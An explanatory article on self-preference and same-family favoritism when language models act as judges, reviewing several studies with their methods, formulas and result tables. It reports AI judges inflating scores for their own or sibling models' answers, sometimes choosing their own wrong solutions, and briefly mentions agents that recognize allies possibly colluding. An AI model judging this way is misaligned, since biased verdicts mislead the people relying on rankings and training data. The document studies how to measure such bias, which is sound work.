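# Self-recognition and same-family favoritism when language models judge and argue with one another

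## What is same-family favoritism, and where could it matter?

Same-family favoritism is a large language model's tendency to give extra credit to text by its own developer's models when it grades other models' work or weighs their arguments. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a lineage, such as the Qwen models or the Claude models. Researchers call a model that scores answers or chooses between them a judge. A candidate is either the model being judged or its answer.

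Suppose a Yi model must choose between two answers to the same request, one written by a different Yi model and the other by a Llama model. The judge sees the request and the two answers, marked A and B, without the models' names. This is blind judging; in labeled judging, the prompt states who wrote each answer. The judge may pick the Yi answer because it is better, so the choice alone is weak evidence of favoritism. It is more useful to compare the choice with how the same answer fares with outside judges, meaning judges from a different family than the model that wrote the answer.

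In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). A judge from each family compared every pairing of candidates on 194 prompts, for 9,312 judgments in all. The Yi judge gave Yi answers a mean support of 0.497, on a scale where 1 means winning every comparison and 0 means losing every one. The three outside judges gave the same answers 0.421 on average. The difference of 0.076 is the same-family lift. The Yi judge still did not put Yi in front, since 0.497 is just under half, but Yi, the weakest of the four candidates, lost less often with its own family's judge. The parallel with the blind case is uncertain because Awuni and colleagues state that they hid authorship from the human raters they used as a check, but do not say whether they hid it from the model judges.

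### How a model judges

A judge is an ordinary language model given a prompt that contains the question, one or more answers, and an instruction on what to return. The model writes its verdict as text, and a script extracts the score or letter.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described the basic formats. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. Either format can include a reference solution. In mathematics, adding one to the prompt reduced the number of trials in which GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer from 14 of 20 to 3 of 20. *JudgeBench* (2024) includes a judge that writes its own reference answer before comparing the candidates. This could favor related models, because their answers may resemble the judge's own.

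Comparing eight candidates in pairs takes 28 judgments per question, and that number grows quickly as candidates are added. Scoring each candidate separately takes only eight, but the scores shift when the judge changes, so a judge that gives every candidate high scores can look partial to its own family.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practicing physicians and then judged all the answers. Each judge used a rubric to give every answer 0 to 5 points for accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and then ranked the eight answers. The ranking did not have to follow the points, and sometimes it didn't. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other seven judges gave them, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. Whether Terra appears to favor its own answers therefore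 depends on whether one uses the points or the ranking.

Pairwise judges also tend to favor answers in a particular position. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the same question twice to get two similar answers, then showed each judge the pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65 percent of cases and Claude-v1 in 24 percent, mostly because Claude-v1 kept choosing the first answer. If answers from a judge's own family appear first more often, this bias looks exactly like favoritism. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the order swapped, and count a win only when the same answer wins both times.

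The remedy can hide a real family preference. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, 55.4 percent of pairs changed winner after the swap and entered the average as ties, which removed any such preference in them. Indecision alone can't explain a rate that high, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability $p$, independently each time, reverses itself with probability $2p(1-p)$, which never exceeds one half.

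### Panels, discussions and debates

A panel combines the scores or votes of several judges into one verdict. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed a panel of diverse models in place of a single judge. Diversity matters because when several judges come from one family, that family's leanings can affect the verdict.

A multi-agent discussion may have no judge. Several models answer a question, read each other's answers and may revise their own. Which answer prevails then depends on which models change theirs. Giving up one's own answer for the one that peers gave is called conformity.

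In judged debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a third picks the winner. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about a long story that the debaters could read but the judge could not. After three rounds, the judge chose an answer from the transcript, once in each order of the debaters. Model judges reached 76 percent accuracy, against 48 percent with no help. Both debaters were copies of the same model, so neither could gain an edge by being more closely related to the judge. In a separate tournament between different models, GPT-4-Turbo was the judge and also ranked as the most persuasive debater. A ranking from one such judge can't show whether the winner argued better or was favored for being the same model as the judge.

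### Four things that often run together

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers more than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency toward answers by other models in its family. Self-recognition is the ability to tell one's own text from text written by others. A response to a label is a change in the verdict when the prompt names or describes an author. People often infer one of these from another, usually concluding that a model recognizes its own text because it prefers that text, but evidence for one is rarely evidence for the other.

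Self-preference can occur without labels. Ansari and colleagues hid the models' names, and all eight judges still ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Showing the names on a subset of 200 questions made the effect slightly smaller. The researchers did not ask the judges to identify their own answers, so the experiment does not show whether the judges recognized them.

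A judge can show family preference even when self-preference is impossible. No judge in the study by Awuni and colleagues scored its own text, yet all four families showed a positive lift, from 0.034 for Llama to 0.084 for Gemma. A judge could also favor its own answers but not those of a sibling with different training. Ansari and colleagues could not test for this because their family average includes the model that wrote the answer.

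Telling a judge whose work it is scoring can change its scores, even if it shows no self-preference when blind. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the task by having ten models each pick 20 story constraints from a shared pool of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then judged the selections on a 7-point scale. Under blind judging, the self-preference estimate was 0.003 points after controlling for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges. That estimate leaves out two judges that barely distinguished between selections; with them it was 0.18. Labeling a selection "your own selection" rather than "another language model" raised its score by about 0.4 points, whether or not the label was true.

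When a judge sees a model's name, that model's reputation can also affect the score. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of which model had written the text. Gemini itself gave large boosts to text labeled "Claude", which does not look like same-family favoritism.

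A judge could recognize its own writing without favoring it. For example, it could notice a phrase it often uses in an essay, correctly conclude that it wrote the essay, and still mark down the factual errors. But a judge may not recognize its own writing at all. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to pick the author of a text from a list of the ten, and the models were right 10 to 11 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) found no consistent self-recognition in ten models, which tended to choose the answer they considered best regardless of its origin.

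A taste that all models share can also look like favoritism of any kind. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) re-analyzed an experiment in which five older models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, papers and films. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones, in 77 to 95 percent of cases. If GPT-4 had been the only judge, this would have looked like self-preference. Across all five models, the extra preference for a model's own text was 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95 percent interval from −0.008 to 0.046, so it may well be zero.

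### Likelihood and perplexity

One candidate explanation for blind favoritism needs a little arithmetic. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The likelihood of a text is the probability the model assigns to the whole of it, usually averaged per token so that long texts do not look improbable merely for being long. Perplexity is the same quantity inverted:

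$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$, given everything before it.

Perplexity depends on both the text and the judge. For example, one judge might assign the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. Their product is 0.064, and its fourth root, the per-token average, is about 0.50, which gives a perplexity of about 2. Another judge, less familiar with this style of writing, might assign the same tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.16. The product is then 0.004, the average is about 0.25 and the perplexity is about 4, the same as if four tokens were equally likely at every step.

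Awuni and colleagues recorded the probability each judge assigned to the tokens in the first 400 characters of each answer. The mean log probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest, which corresponds to per-token probabilities of about 0.50 and 0.25. So a judge can predict its own family's text more easily, even without being told which model wrote it or recognizing the source. It is harder to establish whether this predictability influences the verdict.

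### How the question arose

Zheng and colleagues gave the first report in 2023, as a side result. They mainly wanted to find out whether GPT-4 could stand in for human graders. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six models, and had model judges and 58 people compare the answers. When ties were left out, GPT-4 agreed with the human verdicts 85 percent of the time, slightly more often than the humans agreed with each other.

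They then compared each model's win rate under a given judge with its win rate under the human graders. GPT-4 gave itself a 10 percent higher win rate than the humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25 percent higher one, while GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology for this. But the judges also favored some other models, and the data were few and the differences small, so the paper concludes that it "cannot determine whether the models exhibit a self-enhancement bias". It adds that the question is hard to settle because one cannot easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

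Many early measurements did not separate bias from quality, so later researchers changed how they measure the effect. Ansari and colleagues, for instance, hold the answer fixed and change only the judge. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test set for judges, measures how much more a judge favors a related model than humans do, then subtracts the same excess among six control judges. This removes any overrating that all the judges share.

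### Where it could matter

Same-family favoritism could most obviously matter in model rankings. As early as June 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) listed an MT-Bench score graded by GPT-4 beside a rating based on 42,000 human votes. Another ranking, which *Replacing Judges with Juries* describes, had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with baseline answers from a different version of GPT-4. Every comparison in that ranking includes an answer from the judge's own family, so favoritism would lower the scores of all models from other families.

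Small effects can matter because the top models' scores are close together. Awuni and colleagues found a median gap of 1.09 percentage points between neighbors in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used automatic ranking, and an average lift of 6.7 points. These are different kinds of quantity, so this compares only their size. In medicine, Ansari and colleagues cite a review that found benchmarking studies most often used OpenAI's models as judges. Favoritism in those judgments could affect which model a clinic chooses.

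Judges also select training data. If a judge prefers its family's answers, the next model learns from more of them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied a related case, in which the judge favors a model trained on its own output. They trained copies of the small model Mistral-7B on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, and had the three source models judge the copies against one another. When GPT-4o and Gemini were the judges, the win rate each gave the copy trained on its own answers was on average 23.6 percent above the mean of the two judges' rates for that copy. For GPT-4o and Llama, the figure was −0.1 percent. Models from different companies can be related in this way, since a Mistral model can pick up the habits of OpenAI's models, and developers rarely disclose what they trained on.

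It is least clear how much favoritism matters in groups of agents from several developers. It could determine whose plan the group follows even when no one assigns scores, and labels on peers' messages can change how readily a model conforms. Bai and colleagues mention the concern that agents able to recognize their allies might collude. Their results give this little support, but agents wouldn't need that ability if messages carried their senders' names.

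## How can favoritism be told apart from better answers?

A judge that usually picks its own answers may simply write better ones. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven open-weight models solve the same problems and compare their own solutions with those of seven other models. On 500 mathematics problems, models that were better at solving them preferred their own solutions more often, with a correlation of 0.80. A good judge should behave this way, so how often a judge picks its own answers reflects both their quality and any extra credit the judge gives them.

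To tell favoritism apart from better answers, researchers have compared a judge's verdict with other judges' verdicts on the same answers, with a reference verdict, or with the judge's own verdict on an equally bad answer by another model. Awuni and colleagues measured family preference by comparing verdicts between judges. The studies that used the other two comparisons measured self-preference, so their figures don't directly apply to model families.

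### The same answers, different judges

In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, every judge evaluated all six pairings of the four candidate families in both orders. Averaging the two orders leaves 582 results for each combination of judge family and candidate family.

Let $P(j,c)$ be the average support that judge $j$ gives candidate $c$, with a tie counting as half a win. Each comparison hands out exactly one unit of support, and each candidate takes part in three of the six pairings. A judge's four averages therefore always add up to 2, and it can't raise one candidate without lowering the others. Awuni and colleagues split each average into parts:

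$$P(j,c) = \mu + a_j + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

The overall average $\mu$ is 0.5. The term $a_j$ is judge $j$'s general generosity, which is zero here because every judge has the same total support to give. The term $b_c$ is how well candidate $c$ does with all the judges, and it serves as a measure of the candidate's quality. The remaining term, $\gamma_{jc}$, is the extra support that judge $j$ gives candidate $c$. The $b$ terms sum to zero, and the $\gamma$ terms sum to zero for each judge and for each candidate. Family preference appears in $\gamma_{ff}$, where judge and candidate both come from family $f$.

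The obvious way to look for it is to compare what a judge gives its own family with what it gives the rest. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 0.620. Its four averages add up to 2, so the other three candidates got (2 − 0.620)/3 = 0.460 on average, and the difference is 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others 0.501, a difference of −0.004. On these figures Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks impartial. But in terms of the model, this "row-wise" difference is

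$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c \neq f} P(f,c) = \frac{4}{3}\left(b_f + \gamma_{ff}\right)$$

and $b_f$ is the family's quality. Qwen wrote the strongest answers of the four and Yi the weakest, so an entirely impartial judge would also have put Qwen well above the rest and Yi below. Across the four families, the row-wise scores correlated at 0.95 with the candidates' strength, which Awuni and colleagues estimated with a Bradley–Terry model, a method that turns wins and losses into ratings much as chess federations do.

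The same-family lift avoids this problem because it holds the candidate fixed and changes the judge:

$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f) = \frac{4}{3}\,\gamma_{ff}$$

Now $b_f$ appears in both terms of the subtraction and cancels. The outside judges gave Qwen 0.544, so its lift is 0.076, the same as Yi's. Differences in answer quality had raised Qwen's row-wise score by 0.084 and lowered Yi's by 0.080.

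| Family | Support from own family's judge | Support from outside judges | Row-wise difference | Same-family lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

Gemma and Llama illustrate the problem, since their row-wise scores are almost the same but Gemma's lift is more than twice Llama's. (Rounding accounts for the last digit of Llama's lift.) The average lift over all four families is 0.067 (95 percent interval 0.053 to 0.084), and each family's interval excludes zero.

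Suppose each judge adds 0.057 to its own family's support and, because its total is fixed, takes 0.019 from each of the other three. Yi then gains 0.057 with the Yi judge and loses 0.019 with every outside judge, so the lift is 0.076, or 4/3 of 0.057. A quarter of that lift comes from the outside judges favoring their own families. The lift is therefore a fair measure of how much Yi's result depends on who judges, but it overstates how far the Yi judge departs from a neutral one.

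### How well the lift holds up

Awuni and colleagues also ran a regression in which a shared family had a coefficient of 0.270, meaning that it multiplied the odds of support by 1.31. Adding controls for the candidates' strength, the length of the answers, their similarity in style to the judge's writing and several other factors raised the coefficient to 0.301. Most of these controls came from the same models, so the researchers also had three annotators with graduate training in language processing compare 400 pairs of answers blind. They dropped one annotator under rules fixed in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. For the 248 of these pairs that could be matched to verdicts from all four judges, adding the human verdict to the regression raised the same-family coefficient from 0.370 to 0.382.

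This is weaker support than it looks, because the human check could hardly have come out any other way. All four judges saw each pair, so the human verdict on a pair is the same for every judge, related to a candidate or not, and can't explain a difference between judges. Comparing judges on the same pairs had already controlled for quality that everyone recognizes. A better test would take the pairs on which the Yi judge and the outside judges disagree and see which side the annotators took. If they mostly sided with the Yi judge, then it detected something good in Yi's answers that the others missed. That test would still need more reliable labels, because the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs.

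The same answer can be more predictable to one judge than to another, so predictability could account for some of the same-family effect. Adding it to the regression reduced the same-family coefficient from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61 percent, though the remaining effect was still distinguishable from zero (p = 0.006). Awuni and colleagues do not interpret this drop as the share of the effect caused by familiarity. Coefficients in this kind of regression can shift for purely mathematical reasons when a variable is added, and some common cause could make a judge both find a text easier to predict and rate it higher.

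Answer order affected some judges far more than others. The Gemma judge changed its winner in 78.8 percent of pairs when the answers swapped places, compared with 53.4 percent for Yi, 47.3 for Llama and 42.1 for Qwen. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability $q$ reverses itself with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, so Gemma's rate matches that of such a judge with $q = 0.88$. Because reversals count as ties, the Gemma judge's whole contribution to its family's lift comes from about a fifth of its pairs, yet Gemma still has the largest lift of the four. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the average lift is 0.211. This suggests that reversals dilute the 0.067 lift considerably, although 0.211 isn't a corrected estimate, because Qwen supplies far more of the consistent pairs than Gemma does.

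The direction of the effect looks reliable for these four families, but its size looks uncertain. Awuni and colleagues computed the average lift in 72 ways, varying the treatment of ties, the source of the prompts and the size of the judges. All 72 estimates were positive, ranging from 0.039 to 0.231. When the smaller judges repeated part of the work without the numerical compression used in the main run, the average was 0.066, but the intervals for Qwen and Llama now reached zero. Leaving out the Qwen judge lowered the average to 0.037, while leaving out any other judge left it at 0.071 or more. All the prompts were open-ended and in English.

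The choice of judges also changed who won. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates gave a different outcome from a balanced panel of all four families in 18.5 percent of pairings. The outcome differed from the balanced panel's in 22.1 percent of pairings when only Qwen judged and in 58.3 percent when only Gemma did. Favoritism doesn't explain all of these differences, because Gemma's figure mostly reflects its tendency to pick the first answer, and removing a single family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2 and 13.4 percent of outcomes.

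A more basic limit is that outside judges may share the bias. If all four judges favored the confident, well-organized tone of a typical chatbot, the candidate that wrote this way most would score well with all of them, and the regression would include its advantage in the quality term, $b_c$. The same happens if two families learned from similar data. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, consider using one family only as a judge, but warn that the bias may persist because models' training texts overlap. Shared bias makes the lift too small, so a lift of zero would not show that a judge is neutral. The rank comparison in medicine by Ansari and colleagues has the same weakness, which is one reason other researchers include human scores in the regression.

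### A reference verdict

A neutral verdict on every pair of answers would remove the need to compare judges with each other. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) build a substitute, which they call the gold judgment, by combining the verdicts of three models outside the competition: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

They assume that judge $A$ scores an answer by its true quality plus a bias toward its own work. Let $\delta$ be the difference in quality between $A$'s answer and the opponent's, and $b_A$ the bias. The probability that $A$ picks its own answer is then $\sigma(\delta + b_A)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and gives 0.5 at zero. An unbiased judge would pick the same answer with probability $\sigma(\delta)$. Averaged over all prompts $x$, the difference is the DBG score (for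 the difference between the biased and the gold judge):

$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma(\delta + b_A) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

Favoritism can be measured as the win rate a judge gives itself minus the win rate the gold judgment gives it. Qwen2.5-72B, judging itself against Llama-3.1-70B on a set of everyday requests, gave itself a win rate of 52.3 percent. The gold judgment gave it 54.5 percent, so Qwen slightly underrated itself. Using Llama's judgment as the baseline would have made Qwen look a little partial, because Llama gave Qwen only 50.0 percent. But Llama was also the opponent, and it gave itself 50.0 percent where the gold judgment gave it 45.5.

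A DBG score is reliable only if the gold judgment is neutral. Chen, Wang and colleagues argue that the three models' biases should roughly cancel out, which holds if the biases are small or point in different directions. They tested this by asking people to compare Llama-3.1-70B's and Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 100 requests. The larger model's win rate was 63 percent in the human judgments and 66 percent in the gold judgment, and the two agreed on 74 of the 100 cases. That's reasonable agreement, but because both candidates were Llama models, the comparison can't show whether the gold judges prefer, say, Qwen's answers to Llama's, which would distort a DBG score.

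The score also depends on how evenly matched the two models are, even if the bias stays the same. Between equal models ($\delta = 0$), a bias of 0.4 raises the judge's win rate from 50.0 to 59.9 percent, for a DBG score of 9.9 points. If the judge's answers are much better ($\delta = 3$), the same bias raises the win rate from 95.3 to 96.8 percent, for a score of only 1.5. The reasoning model QwQ-32B gave itself a win rate of 93.0 percent against Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 92.4 percent under the gold judgment. Its score of 0.6 may mean that QwQ is nearly impartial, or only that it had little room to overrate itself.

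Weak judges have the opposite problem. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones and picks at random will choose its own 50 percent of the time. If its answers deserve to win 10 percent of the time, its DBG score is 40 points even with no bias toward itself. Chen, Wang and colleagues report a score of 41.7 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, against Llama-3.1-70B, and 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. They conclude that larger models show less self-preference, but the figures would look much the same if larger models were just better judges.

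### Questions with a right answer

Some tasks need no gold judge. Chen, Wei and colleagues used mathematics problems with a known result, multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge, and programming tasks with automatic tests. They looked at the questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly, and computed two ratios:

$$\text{legitimate share} = \frac{\text{picks own answer, and it is right}}{\text{picks own answer}}$$

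$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{picks own answer, and it is wrong}}{\text{all cases where its own answer is wrong}}$$

Both ratios can be high for the same judge. Suppose a judge answered 95 of 100 such questions correctly and its opponent answered the other 5 correctly. If the judge picks its own answer in 90 of the 95 cases and in 4 of the 5, then 90 of its 94 votes for itself are right, so its legitimate share is 96 percent. Its harmful rate is 80 percent, because it picked its own wrong answer in 4 of the 5 cases where its opponent was right.

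Qwen2.5-72B comes close to this on the mathematics problems. It picked its own solution in 55.2 percent of all comparisons. Where exactly one solution was right, about 97 percent of its votes for itself were correct. When its own solution was the wrong one, the model still chose it 86.2 percent of the time. This harmful rate was 73.5 percent on factual questions and 62.7 percent on programming tasks. Stronger models tended to have higher harmful rates, most clearly in mathematics and factual knowledge. There were exceptions, such as Llama-3.3-70B, which had a rate of only 34.3 percent in mathematics.

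The 86.2 percent figure is based on very little evidence. It is an unweighted average over seven opponents, and against five of them Qwen chose its own wrong solution every time. Those five include models as small as Llama-3.2-1B, which can't often have solved a problem that Qwen got wrong, so each 100 percent rate probably comes from a handful of problems. Against the other two, GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, the rates were 53.3 and 50.0 percent.

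Comparing only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong also leaves out a large part of ordinary judging. When both solutions are correct, they differ only in clarity, length and style, and favoritism would have the most room to affect the verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues exclude these cases on purpose because they have no correct verdict.

But the main difficulty is that the harmful rate can include errors that are harmful but have nothing to do with authorship. A model that wrongly believes a formula applies will use it to solve the problem, and will probably use it again to judge the solutions. It then accepts its own wrong result because that result matches its calculation, and it would accept the same result from any other model.

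### Another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, test for this by taking the judge's own answer out of the comparison. They start from a question on which the judge's answer lost to a reference model's answer, because it was wrong or, on open-ended tasks, because a neutral panel or a stronger model found it worse. They then look for another model whose answer also lost to the same reference answer, and have the judge compare that one with the reference instead. If the judge is merely bad at the question, it should be about as likely to fall for the substitute. Let $s_J(x, o, o_R)$ be the probability that judge $J$ votes for answer $o$ over the reference answer $o_R$ on question $x$. The excess is

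$$\text{excess} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[s_J(x, o_J, o_R) - s_J(x, o_K, o_R)\right]$$

where $o_J$ is the judge's own losing answer and $o_K$ the losing answer of the other model. If several substitutes exist for a question, the researchers average over them. They call the support for substitutes the evaluator quality baseline, and applied it to reruns of four earlier studies, including both of those above, with 37,448 comparisons in all.

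On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured. About half of the findings were no longer statistically significant, and 44 percent showed no bias or a slight preference for the other model's answer.

| Judge | Task | Questions | Support for own losing answer (%) | Support for substitutes (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
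| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 20 | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 29 | 49.7 | 40.3 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 129 | 32.9 | 37.6 | −4.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Factual knowledge | 58 | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Everyday requests | 1,476 | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 59 | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 |

In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B gave 54.1 percent support to its own wrong solutions and 34.1 percent to other models' wrong solutions. A general weakness at these problems can't explain the 20.0-point difference. (Chen, Wei and colleagues report 86.2 percent rather than 54.1 because they count verdicts instead of probabilities and give every opponent equal weight.) Llama-3.1-8B showed no such extra support for its own wrong solutions. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has a DBG score of 41.7, gave about 50 percent support to inferior answers whichever model wrote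 them, as it would if it chose at random.

The average reduction of 89.6 percent can hide differences between judges. It appears to be a plain average of each judge's percentage reduction, in which a judge that falls below zero counts as a reduction of more than 100 percent. In mathematics, the average reduction is 99 percent, but Qwen2.5-72B kept more than a third of its original figure. Large judges generally kept more than small ones. On factual questions, seven of the eleven judges still showed a significant excess, including all five Qwen models.

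An effect that is no longer statistically significant may still be real. Qwen2.5-7B still showed a 9.4-point effect in mathematics, but with 29 questions it narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.051). Strong models make few mistakes, so this method has the least data on the judges that people are most likely to use.

It also matters whether the substitutes match the judge's own answers in quality, since two answers can both lose to the reference answer and still differ a good deal. Roytburg and colleagues found that a judge's win rate and that of its substitutes correlated at 0.85, so the match is decent on average. They got similar but noisier results when they used only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge, or only models of similar overall accuracy. The match is most doubtful for the news summaries, where GPT-4's substitutes came from newer models such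 as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. GPT-4's negative excess may well mean that these models' losing summaries were better than its own, rather than that GPT-4 is biased against itself.

Some of the substitute answers came from models in the judge's own family. If judges favor their own family, they would overrate these answers too, and the measured excess would be too small. Leaving these answers out barely changed the results, but this is weak evidence about family preference because the effect of leaving them out depends on how many there were.

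The baseline can also change what a remedy seems to achieve. Chen, Wei and colleagues let judges reason step by step before giving a verdict, and Qwen2.5-7B's harmful rate in mathematics fell from 56.9 to 19.3 percent. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated this with substitutes, the benefit was inconsistent, and for Qwen models the excess tended to rise. These results are compatible because a judge that works through the problem is more likely to notice a wrong solution, whether its own or another model's, so the gap between the two need not shrink.

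### Partiality or different standards

Two answers matched on correctness can still differ in style. A judge's own wrong solution might be tidier or more detailed than the substitute, or use notation the judge handles better. The 20 points that remain for Qwen2.5-72B could come from any of these differences.

Style seems to account for part of what these methods measure. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, and removed DeepSeek-V3 from the gold panel for this test. The DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training fell from 18.7 to 7.2. In the regression by Awuni and colleagues, however, similarity in style was not a significant predictor (p = 0.91). But they measured similarity with a program that compares the general meaning and tone of texts, which would largely miss features such as lists, headings or hedging.

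A lift could also come from a standard of quality that a family's models share. Suppose a developer trains its models to spell out every step. These models will write thorough answers, and as judges they may reward thoroughness in any answer, including one from Llama. They would show a positive lift because their relatives write this way more often than other models do. Whether this counts as favoritism depends on whether thoroughness deserves the credit. If readers want the steps, the outside judges are undervaluing these answers. None of the three comparisons can settle this for open-ended questions, because each takes its standard of quality from other judges.

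An experiment could test whether a judge favors its own family because of its standards or for some other reason by changing an answer's style and keeping its author, or the reverse. If the judge gives a Llama answer the same extra credit once it has been rewritten to be as thorough as the answers from the judge's own family, the judge is applying one standard evenly. If its own family's answers still get extra credit when thoroughness is equal, the preference has some other cause. Awuni and colleagues propose a similar test for familiarity, which would make an answer more or less predictable to the judge without changing its quality. A ranking from a single judge tilts toward that judge's family whatever the cause, but correcting the tilt requires knowing the cause, because a clearer definition of a good answer might fix a difference in standards but would not reduce a preference for familiar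 text.

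## How large is it, and which judges show it?

Most judges still show some favoritism after researchers adjust for quality, but its size varies widely between models and tasks. Claude judges favored other Claude models in both studies that tested this against human ratings. Most of the evidence on GPT judges also shows favoritism, while results for Llama judges conflict. An average across studies would mean little, because some report points on a scale and others report places in a ranking or changes in odds. Many results described as family preference come partly or wholly from judges rating their own answers.

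### Answers by other models of the family

A test of family preference has to set aside the judge's own answers. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) did this with nine models available in 2024: three Claude models and two each from the GPT, Llama and Mistral families. Each model answered 596 prompts, each a question or a request for a summary. All nine then scored the 5,364 answers on six criteria, including helpfulness, completeness and factual correctness. Three trained people scored every answer on the same criteria, and the study used their average as its measure of quality.

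The analysis is a regression that predicts the score judge $j$ gives an answer on criterion $d$:

$$\text{score} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j H + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_f\,[\text{sibling's answer}] + \eta_d + \varepsilon$$

Here $H$ is the average human score, $\beta_j$ is how closely the judge follows it, and $\delta_j$ is the judge's general generosity. Each bracket equals 1 if its description fits and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma_j$ is self-preference and $\lambda_f$ is family $f$'s preference for siblings, meaning other models in the same family. The remaining terms are a constant, an adjustment for the criterion and an error. Suppose $\beta_j$ is 0.8, $\gamma_j$ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If people rate two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.4 to the one from an unrelated model and 0.65 to its own.

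The Claude and GPT judges scored their siblings' answers higher than the human ratings warranted, and the Llama and Mistral judges did not. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favored their own answers, but the two older Claude models barely did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. A family can therefore show family preference even if some of its members show almost no self-preference.

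The effects are small in absolute terms. Spiliopoulou and colleagues put self-preference at roughly 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the judges were lenient, and most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so 0.02 is about the difference between the average scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

The human ratings are a weak point. All three raters gave the same score in 81 percent of cases, but mainly because nearly everything scored high. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.28, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. If $H$ is a noisy measure of quality, the regression doesn't correct for quality enough. A strong model then looks biased when it rates its own good answers highly, and a weak model looks harsh on itself when it rates its own poor answers low. The results for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B resemble this pattern. The error should affect the family result less, at least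 for GPT, because GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo rated each other and the two errors should roughly cancel. The main estimates also changed little when the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from other model families, or dropped the weakest models.

*PRIMEAPE*, the multilingual test set, also compares judges with people and lists each pair of related models separately. It measures excess favoritism relative to both the human choices and the six control judges. In two of the twelve pairs, a model judges itself.

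| Judge | Related model | Language of the answers | Excess preference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4 | English | 11.0 | 8.8 to 13.4 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini | Six others | 5.3 | 3.9 to 6.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | English | −7.0 | −8.7 to −5.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Itself | Six others | 10.0 | 8.4 to 11.5 |
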